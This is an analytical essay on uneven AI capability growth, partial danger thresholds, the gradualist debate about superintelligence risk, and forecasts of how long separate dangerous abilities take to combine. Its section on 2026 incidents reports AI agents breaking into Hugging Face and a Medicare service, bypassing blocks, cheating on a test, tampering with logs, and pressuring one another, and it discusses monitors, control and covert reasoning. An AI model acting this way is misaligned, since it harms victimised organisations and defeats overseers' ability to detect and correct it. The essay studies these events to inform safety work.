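Toner argues that jaggedness makes it risky for defenders to wait for better models before putting much effort into defensive uses, because defensive abilities could lag behind others. Waiting would be reasonable if AI improved evenly at everything. She wants people to work as hard as they can now on AI for cyberdefence, biodefence and safety research, in the hope that these become some of its strengths.

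One objection is that attack and defence often use the same skill. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same ability whether the finder wants to repair it or exploit it, so a model that improves at this becomes more useful to both sides. Some people go further and expect the newest models to protect against attacks by any older one. Toner accepts that this can partly work in some cases, but treats it as only one part of using the adaptation buffer.

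The objection is strongest for finding flaws and weaker for the rest of the defender's work. An attacker needs only one flaw that works and can check it immediately. The PHP maintainers needed a repair that wouldn't break millions of existing programs, which is harder to test and depends on knowing how other people use the language. Given the usual causes of jaggedness, AI should therefore get good at finding flaws before it gets good at choosing repairs. In biology, the shared skill covers even less of the defender's work, because someone who has designed a vaccine still has to test and manufacture it.

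Even a skill that attackers and defenders share helps defenders only if they use it. A bank with the best security model available can still leave a flaw unpatched for months because nobody has permission to restart the server. Much of what Toner recommends doesn't require AI, including training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack.

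## How separate thresholds divide the critical period

An AI system can become very dangerous in one respect long before it could take over the world. It crosses a partial threshold when one of its abilities is enough to cause one kind of severe harm, but it still lacks the combination of abilities needed for a takeover. A model that could black out a country unaided would have crossed one, even if it could not persuade anyone or survive outside its developer's computers. When abilities arrive years apart, AI systems cross several partial thresholds before the first critical try.

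### Several dangerous moments instead of one

Suppose that a takeover requires hacking, persuasion and autonomous replication, and that they become dangerous two years apart.

| Year | New ability | Possible disaster | Chance to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hacking | Long blackouts and hospitals without computers | How to detect AI intruders and repair software quickly |
| 2 | Persuasion | Fraud on a huge scale, and break-ins with help from employees | Whom AI systems approach, and how to confirm that an instruction is genuine |
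| 4 | Autonomous replication | Takeover | None, if the takeover succeeds |

The order in which abilities arrive limits what people can learn before all of them are present. Five abilities can form 30 incomplete sets, from single abilities to groups of four. If the abilities arrive one at a time, people see only four of those sets. They could work for years with a system that is good at hacking and AI research and learn little about one that is good at persuasion and replication.

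Crossing a partial threshold is also too dangerous to treat as practice, since a model that crosses one in biology could help somebody kill millions. A disaster on that scale might even leave people less able to learn, if it kills researchers or weakens governments. The least harmful way to learn is from failures that someone catches while the damage is still small.

### The gradualist argument

Gradualists hope that the earlier failures will teach people enough to prevent the last one. Their argument has four premises:

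1. Partial failures come before any system has the full combination.
2. People survive them.
3. People notice them and respond.
4. What people learn still works on a system that has the full combination.

In *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Collier argues that if progress is continuous, even if it is relatively fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and Collier points out that it has spent plenty of time there. She thinks his case depends on a sharp break between today's systems and the dangerous one, because otherwise studying today's systems should help.

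Clara Collier later said in an online discussion that she thinks gradual progress gives a good reason why people might survive, though she was not predicting that they would. In her view, that is enough to refute a book that treats extinction as certain. She also doubts that every misaligned superintelligence could take over. Making a biological weapon, for example, may require slow physical experiments however clever the designer is. If she is right, AI could surpass human experts for a long time without being able to defeat everyone, and the outcome would depend heavily on how people responded in the meantime.

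In MacAskill's version, AI systems take part in the learning. In his review of the book, he objects that it skips the period between roughly human ability and strong superintelligence. He asks whether people can align or control a system slightly below human level, then whether they and that system can manage the next one, and so on, rather than whether people can align a superintelligence by themselves. He has put the chance of an AI takeover at 1% to 10%, and he favours many partial measures, including having the option to slow AI down.

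This chain works best if AI becomes useful for safety research before it becomes good at what a takeover requires. OpenAI's ratings are not encouraging, since hacking reached Critical before AI research reached High. But a system that can hack yet could not take over might still be a useful assistant if its developer can keep it under control.

The value of all this learning depends on quantities that nobody knows. Suppose that the final system would have a 50% chance of taking over if people had learned nothing, and that *k* partial failures come first. People notice each failure with probability *n*, and each one they notice removes a share *c* of the remaining risk. If they notice the failures independently, the expected risk at the end is

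0.5 × (1 − *nc*)ᵏ

| Case | *k* | *n* | *c* | Final risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons carry over well | 4 | 90% | 30% | 14% |
| Lessons carry over well, but people miss most failures | 4 | 30% | 30% | 34% |
| Lessons carry over poorly | 4 | 90% | 5% | 42% |
| Lessons carry over poorly, but there are more failures | 12 | 90% | 5% | 29% |
| Lessons do not carry over | 4 | 90% | 0% | 50% |

The fourth case assumes that people survive every small failure, so it is a weaker reason to want many of them than it seems. If each partial failure had a 2% chance of becoming an unrecoverable catastrophe, the total risk would be 46% with four failures and 44% with twelve, because the extra lessons would barely make up for the added danger.

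A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* likewise argues about the whole debate that showing people have some way to learn does not settle whether they will learn enough.

### The general who gets one soldier a day

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered MacAskill with an example. A ruler gives his general only one new soldier a day and believes that the general can therefore never stage a coup. But there will still be a first day on which a coup could succeed. On that day the ruler has to rely on the general's loyalty, which he has tested only while the general was too weak to win.

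Reading the general's mind would give the ruler only limited help. If the ruler caught him wondering whether a coup would work yet, he could try to train the thought out of him, but he could not test beforehand whether the training would hold once a coup became possible. An AI system may be harder to judge than the general, because the system itself is likely to change as it gains power.

In this example, fifty soldiers is a partial threshold, enough for the general to rob a bank but not to seize the capital. Suppose the ruler thinks there is a 50% chance that the general is loyal, a 30% chance that he is disloyal and impatient, and a 20% chance that he is disloyal and patient. An impatient general would rob the bank, so if a year passes without a robbery, the ruler can eliminate the impatient case. The chance that the general is disloyal then falls from 50% to about 29% (20 out of the remaining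 70). But another quiet year would not lower it further, because a patient general behaves like a loyal one until he can win.

The ruler can also use the time to hire guards. If he adds one for every soldier, the general may never be able to carry out a successful coup, whatever he wants. Bensinger's example is a strong argument against relying on the general's past behaviour, but a weaker one against using the time to build defences. Bensinger would probably answer that companies racing each other will not build enough defences. He describes them as fixing each mishap just well enough to carry on until the next, which is tolerable only while the mishaps are small.

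Max Harms's *Contra Collier on IABIED* agrees that a slow approach is useful, but as practice on easier problems rather than a second attempt at the hard one. Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid spotted too late for more than one attempt to deflect it. Earlier space missions would be highly relevant, but people would still have only one attempt because failure would kill everyone.

Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. The founder of a shoe company can redesign a shoe many times but gets one chance to make that company succeed. Some mistakes along the way are harmless, but that does not make the whole project repeatable.

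In the thread where Clara Collier answered her critics, another commenter denies that any single AI system will be decisive. The commenter expects AI systems to gradually take over more of the economy and government, with developers fixing each generation's faults in the next. Others reply that people could then lose control without any obvious moment at which to stop.

### Which lessons carry over

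Most of the disagreement is over the fourth premise. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a 2025 review by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, identifies the same gap in the book. By the time anyone builds a superintelligence, powerful AI may have been around for years, and researchers may have far more experience of AI systems misbehaving. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that such changes will not affect the outcome, but Shlegeris disagrees and complains that the book hardly discusses the question.

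Good security practice probably carries over best. Separating computers from the internet, keeping reliable records and limiting who can use a password all restrict what a system can do, whatever its goals are. Incident response also carries over, since a hospital that has practised working without its computers can do so again whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI system. These measures work until a system becomes good enough to defeat them, and that is more likely to happen if the last ability takes a long time to arrive.

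The means of correcting mistakes can also fail. In November 1982, engineers sent a software update to Viking 1, a lander on Mars, to protect its ageing battery. According to Yudkowsky, the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive instructions, so the engineers could not send a repair. A misaligned AI system could have a reason to cause this kind of failure deliberately.

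Lessons about how a system behaves are much less certain to carry over. Bensinger thinks today's methods mostly fix individual misbehaviours without addressing their causes. For example, companies trained models to refuse dangerous requests in English, but users got past the refusals by asking in Portuguese. Collier replies that some fixes have lasted. Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious in 2023 for its hostility to users, and such behaviour is now very rare in ChatGPT, which had 700 million weekly users when she wrote. She agrees, though, that the methods that worked on a 2023 chatbot may not work on more capable and independent systems. Neither example involves a system that had a realistic chance of winning, which is the case that matters most.

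Yudkowsky argues that experience can also produce confident false beliefs, and that a country may not get another war in which to correct them. His example is France, which built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders, based on what it had learned in the First World War. French planners wrongly expected a German army to need at least three days to cross the Ardennes forest, and probably a week.

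### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems at least twice. By then AI's hacking ability was well ahead of its other dangerous abilities, so these incidents are a useful test of the gradualist premises.

The better-documented incident is the intrusion at Hugging Face in July. The other involved a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the AI Incident Database, an agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly got past repeated blocks, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. As far as officials knew, it did not reach anyone's personal Medicare information. The agent was doing ordinary research, so strange behaviour in hacking tests cannot explain both incidents.

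Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The September date for Australia comes from Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 18 June | An agent enters non-public parts of the Medicare statistics service |
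| 5 July | OpenAI's security team investigates an outage that agents caused, then lets testing resume |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full findings |
| September | The Australian government learns of the June incident |

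The first two premises fit these cases well. The failures happened when AI systems could not yet take over, and people survived them easily. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, and Australia's prime minister said the direct effects of the Medicare breach were minor, although he also called the breach "completely unacceptable".

The evidence for the third premise is weaker. About seven weeks passed between the first signs in May and the alert in July because the team that saw the signs did not get them to the people responsible for responding. Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the activity first. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its July disclosure that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems before the two companies made contact. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that the FBI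 also knew before OpenAI did.

The first estimates of the scale were also far too low. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), an independent review found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, not one or two as previously thought.

OpenAI could have caught this behaviour with software it already used to monitor the written reasoning of many of its models, but it did not run that software on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The failure was therefore partly one of coverage and communication, which companies can learn to avoid.

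OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and at the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It began requiring monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. It also wrote clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

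There was little time to apply these lessons. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model rated Critical for hacking, on 3 September, about six weeks after disclosing the break-in and eight days after publishing its findings. The Australian government had even less opportunity to learn from the incident in Australia, because it did not hear about it for about three months.

The incidents provide only indirect evidence on the fourth premise, since the agents at Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, not take over. But they do show that a system's conduct can depend heavily on its circumstances. In a later experiment, OpenAI gave a model the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT, and the model's tendency to attack the company's infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This result is encouraging about those safeguards, but it is also a reason not to assume that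 a system that behaves well in one setting will behave well in another.

The agents also differed from one another. Some recognised that the hacking was unethical and refused to take part. One hesitated, then went ahead after another agent told it to go and set a six-minute deadline. A developer that had studied each agent alone could easily have missed this.

### A security failure or an alignment failure

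In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) treat the events mainly as a security failure. They think known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, and that further money would do more good in control than in alignment. Control here means limiting what an agent can do even if its goals are bad. They also see support for their "continuity hypothesis" in the fact that the agents' behaviour became public, and drew a fierce reaction, while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did.

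They acknowledge that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly an ability such as hacking could advance while others lagged. Their overconfidence in companies is awkward for gradualists in general, because people can learn from small failures only if companies act on what they already know.

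Many alignment researchers are more worried by what the agents were trying to do. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the review by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control. According to the review, the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days to make the cheating look legitimate and tried to tamper with logs. These researchers worry that a more capable system with the same tendencies might hide them, so recorded incidents could become rarer while the danger grew. As Kapoor and Narayanan describe this view, alignment will get harder as agents learn to reason covertly.

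The two readings lead to much the same advice for companies now, including monitoring agents and restricting their access, but they differ on how long such measures will keep working. The evidence from July favours Kapoor and Narayanan on the cause of that break-in, since OpenAI had left effective monitoring switched off. It does not show that the same monitoring would catch a system trying to evade it.

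In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Zvi Mowshowitz took a position between the gradualists and Yudkowsky in 2025. He thought even "slow" progress was fast enough that people would effectively get one attempt. But he also thought they would get many clear warnings first, and that they were ignoring them. He believed a few years, or even months, with systems below superintelligence could help a lot if people used them well. OpenAI's response to the July break-in shows that a company can act on a warning, at least when the warning is public and embarrassing.

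Less visible failures may need a more systematic approach. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log every incident and investigate the most serious ones, including what motivated the agents. If investigators kept finding similar motives at companies with very different security, better security alone would be a less convincing remedy.

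## Forecasts of the time from first dangerous ability to full combination

The incidents of 2026 happened while AI systems still lacked several of the abilities that a takeover would require. How long people have to learn from such incidents depends on the time between the arrival of the first required ability and the arrival of the last. Few forecasters have tried to estimate this interval. Most predict when AI will be able to do nearly all human work, and their answers range from 2027 to the middle of the century.

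### Where to start counting

The interval has already begun if it is counted from Anthropic's precautionary designation in biology in May 2025. Someone who wants firmer evidence might count from hacking instead. The table shows how this choice changes the length of the interval, assuming for illustration that the last ability arrives in December 2030.

| Starting point | Date | Elapsed by early December 2026 | Whole interval |
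|---|---|---|---|
| First precautionary designation in biology | May 2025 | About 18 months | About 5½ years |
| First High rating in hacking | February 2026 | 10 months | Nearly 5 years |
| First Critical rating in hacking | September 2026 | 3 months | About 4¼ years |
| First severe harm | Not yet | None | Unknown |

The last row counts from the first severe harm rather than the first dangerous ability. In October 2026 the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* still treated such an attack as a future event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts made in May and June by a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests). The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that AI would cause an event with at least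 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Counting from the first severe harm would give an interval of zero if that harm were the full catastrophe, no matter how many years the separate abilities had taken to arrive.

The end of the interval depends just as much on a choice, in this case what level of ability a catastrophe is assumed to require. By November 2026 OpenAI had rated models at least High in biology, hacking and AI research. If a catastrophe required only those three abilities at that level, the interval would have ended after 16 months, but if it required all three at the Critical level, models would still lack two of them.

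### How correlation changes the gap

Suppose that a catastrophe requires four abilities and that a forecaster gives all four the same median arrival date. The uncertainty about each date follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of three years. The expected gap between the first arrival and the last also depends on whether the dates tend to be early or late together.

To see why, write the arrival date of ability *i* as

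*T*ᵢ = *m* + *σ* × (√*ρ* × *Z* + √(1 − *ρ*) × *e*ᵢ)

Here *m* is the median date, *σ* is the standard deviation and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of the dates. *Z* stands for luck that affects every ability, such as a chip shortage, and *e*ᵢ for luck that affects only one, such as a slow series of laboratory experiments. Both are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Subtracting one arrival date from another removes *m* and *Z*, because every date contains them. Only the separate luck remains, so

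expected gap = *d* × *σ* × √(1 − *ρ*)

The factor *d* is the average distance between the highest and lowest of several such draws, about 2.06 for four abilities and 2.33 for five. With four independent abilities, the expected gap is 2.06 × 3, or about 6.2 years. With a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, √(1 − *ρ*) is about 0.32 and the expected gap falls to about 2.0 years.

The last column of the next table moves the median of one ability four years later and leaves the other three where they were.

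| Correlation between each pair | Expected gap, equal medians | Expected gap, one median four years later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 years | 7.5 years |
| 0.5 | 4.4 years | 6.1 years |
| 0.9 | 2.0 years | 4.8 years |
| 1 | 0 | 4.0 years |

The gap is short only when the correlation is very high. At a correlation of 0.5, more than two thirds of the gap remains. Even a perfect correlation does not remove a gap that comes from different medians. If one ability is harder than the rest, faster AI progress in general brings all the dates forward but leaves that ability four years behind.

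This calculation depends on how much earlier than forecast weapons assistance will arrive if hacking arrives two years early, and nobody has measured that kind of correlation. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but that describes whether models that rank high on one test also rank high on another. If hacking arrives early, AI research will probably be early by nearly as much, since both depend on programming, chips and investment. Laboratory skill depends on these too, but also on robots and slow experiments, so its date is probably less closely tied to the others.

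A high correlation also means that forecasters should substantially revise their dates for the remaining abilities when the first one arrives. Suppose the median for every ability was 2030 and hacking arrived in 2027. If the correlation is 0.9, a forecaster who knows nothing else should expect the next ability 2.7 years early, about four months after hacking. If the dates are independent, the forecast stays at 2030.

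### Davidson's takeoff model

In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, that directly forecast how long AI would take to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. His median forecast was about three years.

Davidson estimated how long it would take for "effective compute", meaning computing power multiplied by the quality of the software, to grow enough to train the more capable AI. His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much. If only people did the research, he estimated, effective compute would grow tenfold about every two years, so a 10,000-fold increase would take eight years. A fuller model, in which AI increasingly helps with research on software and chips, reduced the estimate to five years. When he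 ran that model many times with different values for its uncertain inputs, the median was about three years.

| Years from 20% to 100% of tasks | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations, whole economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Simulations, AI software and hardware research | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Davidson's own judgement, whole economy | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |

Davidson's well-known estimate is three years, but his range runs from about four months to 20 years. In his results, the easier it is to build AI that can do everything, the smaller the capability gap and the faster developers close it. An early arrival would therefore tend to come with a short interval, which would leave the least time to prepare.

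The model places every AI system on a single scale of effective compute, much like the general factor. This amounts to a correlation of 1 in the notation above, so the whole interval comes from some tasks being harder than others. A single scale is convenient for forecasting economic milestones but doesn't help with dangerous ones. Davidson acknowledged that the model could not predict when AI would be superhuman at persuasion or deception, or when it would become aware of its own situation.

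Parts of the model are now out of date. Davidson guessed that investors would fully recognize AI's importance around 2034, which Astral Codex Ten already called much too conservative in 2023. His median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence within about a year. They chose 2027 as the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario appeared, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

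Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have revised the dates several times since. In December 2025, their *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than their earlier model had. They defined full automation as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. By April 2026, coding agents had improved faster than they expected, and their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

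Lifland and Kokotajlo's estimates of the interval have changed less than their predicted dates. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the scenario. At that pace, the scenario's year-long progression from automated programming to superintelligence would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff shifted it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median estimate of the interval was about one year, and Lifland's was about two.

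In April they also moved their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks earlier by about a year and a half, roughly as far as Kokotajlo moved his median for programming. They evidently regard the milestones as highly correlated. That correlation reflects their model and beliefs, and nobody can yet check it against when the abilities actually arrive.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a change made in August that lengthened the interval slightly by adding the time it takes to train a new model before anyone can benefit from better software. The forecasters' colleague Brendan Halstead went further and assumed a 25% chance that some unknown delay would keep the interval from automated programming to expert-level AI above six months.

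METR then estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's own contribution must have sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this speedup five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now think AI that outperforms a team of the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

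Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when the AI researcher would arrive. Simple extrapolations, for instance of how much of Anthropic's research AI had automated, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure gave a median of February 2027. These methods are less independent than they look, since most rely on Anthropic's figures or METR's assessment of the company. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and the group warned that it had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors.

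If AI could do all white-collar work by the end of 2027, most of the abilities that need only a computer would be in place about two and a half years after the first biology designation, though laboratory skill could still be missing. A warning from Paul Christiano, who had long expected gradual progress, concerns the full combination more directly. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months, which would make the interval two to two and a half years from May 2025. Christiano was describing a danger he considered real, not the date he thought most likely, and Mowshowitz's round-up includes many sceptics.

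### Expert panels

Larger panels expect a much longer wait. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists when most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their valuable non-physical tasks. The system can cost at most five times as much as the professionals. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert answered 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster answered 2047. These dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely.

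If AGI is used as a stand-in for the full combination, it would arrive about 25 years after the first biology designation, ten times the interval the November forecasts imply. Some of the difference comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. But the panel also answered six months before METR's estimate appeared. It had to allow for regulation, high costs and its members' reluctance to agree, while the AI Futures Project assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

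Wording can change a forecast by decades, even among the same people. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Only the second milestone requires companies to replace people with machines. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues also note that different framings of the same milestone can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

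Surveys about harm leave out jobs but group the dangerous abilities together. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks over the following five years. The experts estimated a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, from "dangerous capabilities" if organisations and governments carried on as usual. This category includes hacking, persuasion, weapons development, AI development and self-replication. An expert who feared one very costly cyberattack and another who feared a takeover could both have answered 20%, even though they expected AI to have very different numbers of these abilities by 2030.

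### Why few forecasts measure the interval

The table sets these forecasts side by side.

| Forecast | Made | Method | Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, for Open Philanthropy | 2023 | Economic model with simulations | AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks | All cognitive tasks | About 3 years |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | Scenario | Automated programming | Superintelligence | About 1 year |
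| Lifland and Kokotajlo | February 2026 | Model and judgement | Automated programming | Superintelligence | About 2 years and 1 year |
| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | Expert survey in three rounds | None | Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities | 21.5% within 5 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Expert panel | None | AGI | Median 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Extrapolation and model | None | All white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

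Only three of the six forecasts give an interval, and all three start from an economic or programming milestone. Hacking had reached OpenAI's highest level by September 2026, when AI companies still needed their programmers, so an interval that begins with automated programming starts after one dangerous ability is already present. The intervals also end too late, because a system could have everything it needs for a particular catastrophe long before it can do every cognitive task or becomes superintelligent. The late start makes the intervals too short and the late end makes them too long, so the errors partly cancel, but nobody knows by how much.

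Asking experts for a separate date for each ability can give a misleading estimate of the gap between them. Suppose half of a panel expects hacking in 2027 and persuasion in 2029, while the other half expects them in 2035 and 2037. Every member believes the gap will be two years. Someone who saw only the two lists of dates and treated them as independent would pair each hacking date with each persuasion date and get gaps of two, ten, six and two years, with an average of five.

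A survey could avoid this by asking each person for the gap itself, or for the date of one ability if another arrives in a given year. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried a version of the conditional approach. They asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, if hypothetical events occurred. The study was a small pilot about the consequences of automating AI research, and it did not cover when hacking, weapons and persuasion abilities would arrive.

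### Forecasts that have come due

None of the forecasts of the whole interval can be checked yet, but some forecasts about parts of it can. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers and many worried about AI. They estimated, among other things, the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during 2025.

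| Forecast | Median answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI raises hacking from Low to Medium | 60% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises autonomy from Low to Medium | 65% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises biological, chemical and other weapons from Medium to High | 30% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises persuasion from Medium to High | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |
| Best score on Cybench, a set of professional hacking exercises | 62% | 82% |
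| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming tasks | 88% | 80.9% |

Epoch AI considers weapons the clearest miss among the ratings, because forecasters doubted that models could give novices meaningful help. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, since OpenAI raised the rating as a precaution and the laboratory trial found no significant benefit to novices from mid-2025 models. The forecasters may have been right about the models' abilities even though they didn't expect OpenAI's decision.

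The forecasting error on a written virology test is harder to dispute. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gathered predictions from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median respondent did not expect models to match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030, but the researchers then tested models and found that they already had. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the specialists had put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% without such abilities and 1.5% with them. They had therefore dated a fivefold increase in risk at least several years too late.

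Several more recent forecasts of ability have also been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 participants in the 2025 survey, made predictions on 14 January 2026. About a month later, she called her software predictions "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

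*AI 2027* erred in the other direction by predicting progress that was too fast. By August its forecasters estimated that real progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, and that the speed-up from AI's own research was further behind than most other measures. Three months later, they judged this speed-up to be ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

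Expertise has not been a reliable guide to which forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions about AI and other global risks. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall.

Forecasting errors change the expected gap between abilities only if they differ from one ability to another. If hacking and biology both arrive three years early, the forecast gap is still correct. Progress on both Cybench and the virology test was faster than forecast, which suggests that some of the error is shared. But progress on SWE-Bench Verified was slower than forecast in the same year, and the virology forecast was wrong by at least several years, while the Cybench forecast was off by only 20 percentage points. With so few results, the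 correlation between errors could plausibly be anywhere from moderate to very high. In the example with four equal medians, a moderate correlation gives a gap of more than four years, and a very high one gives a gap of two years or less.
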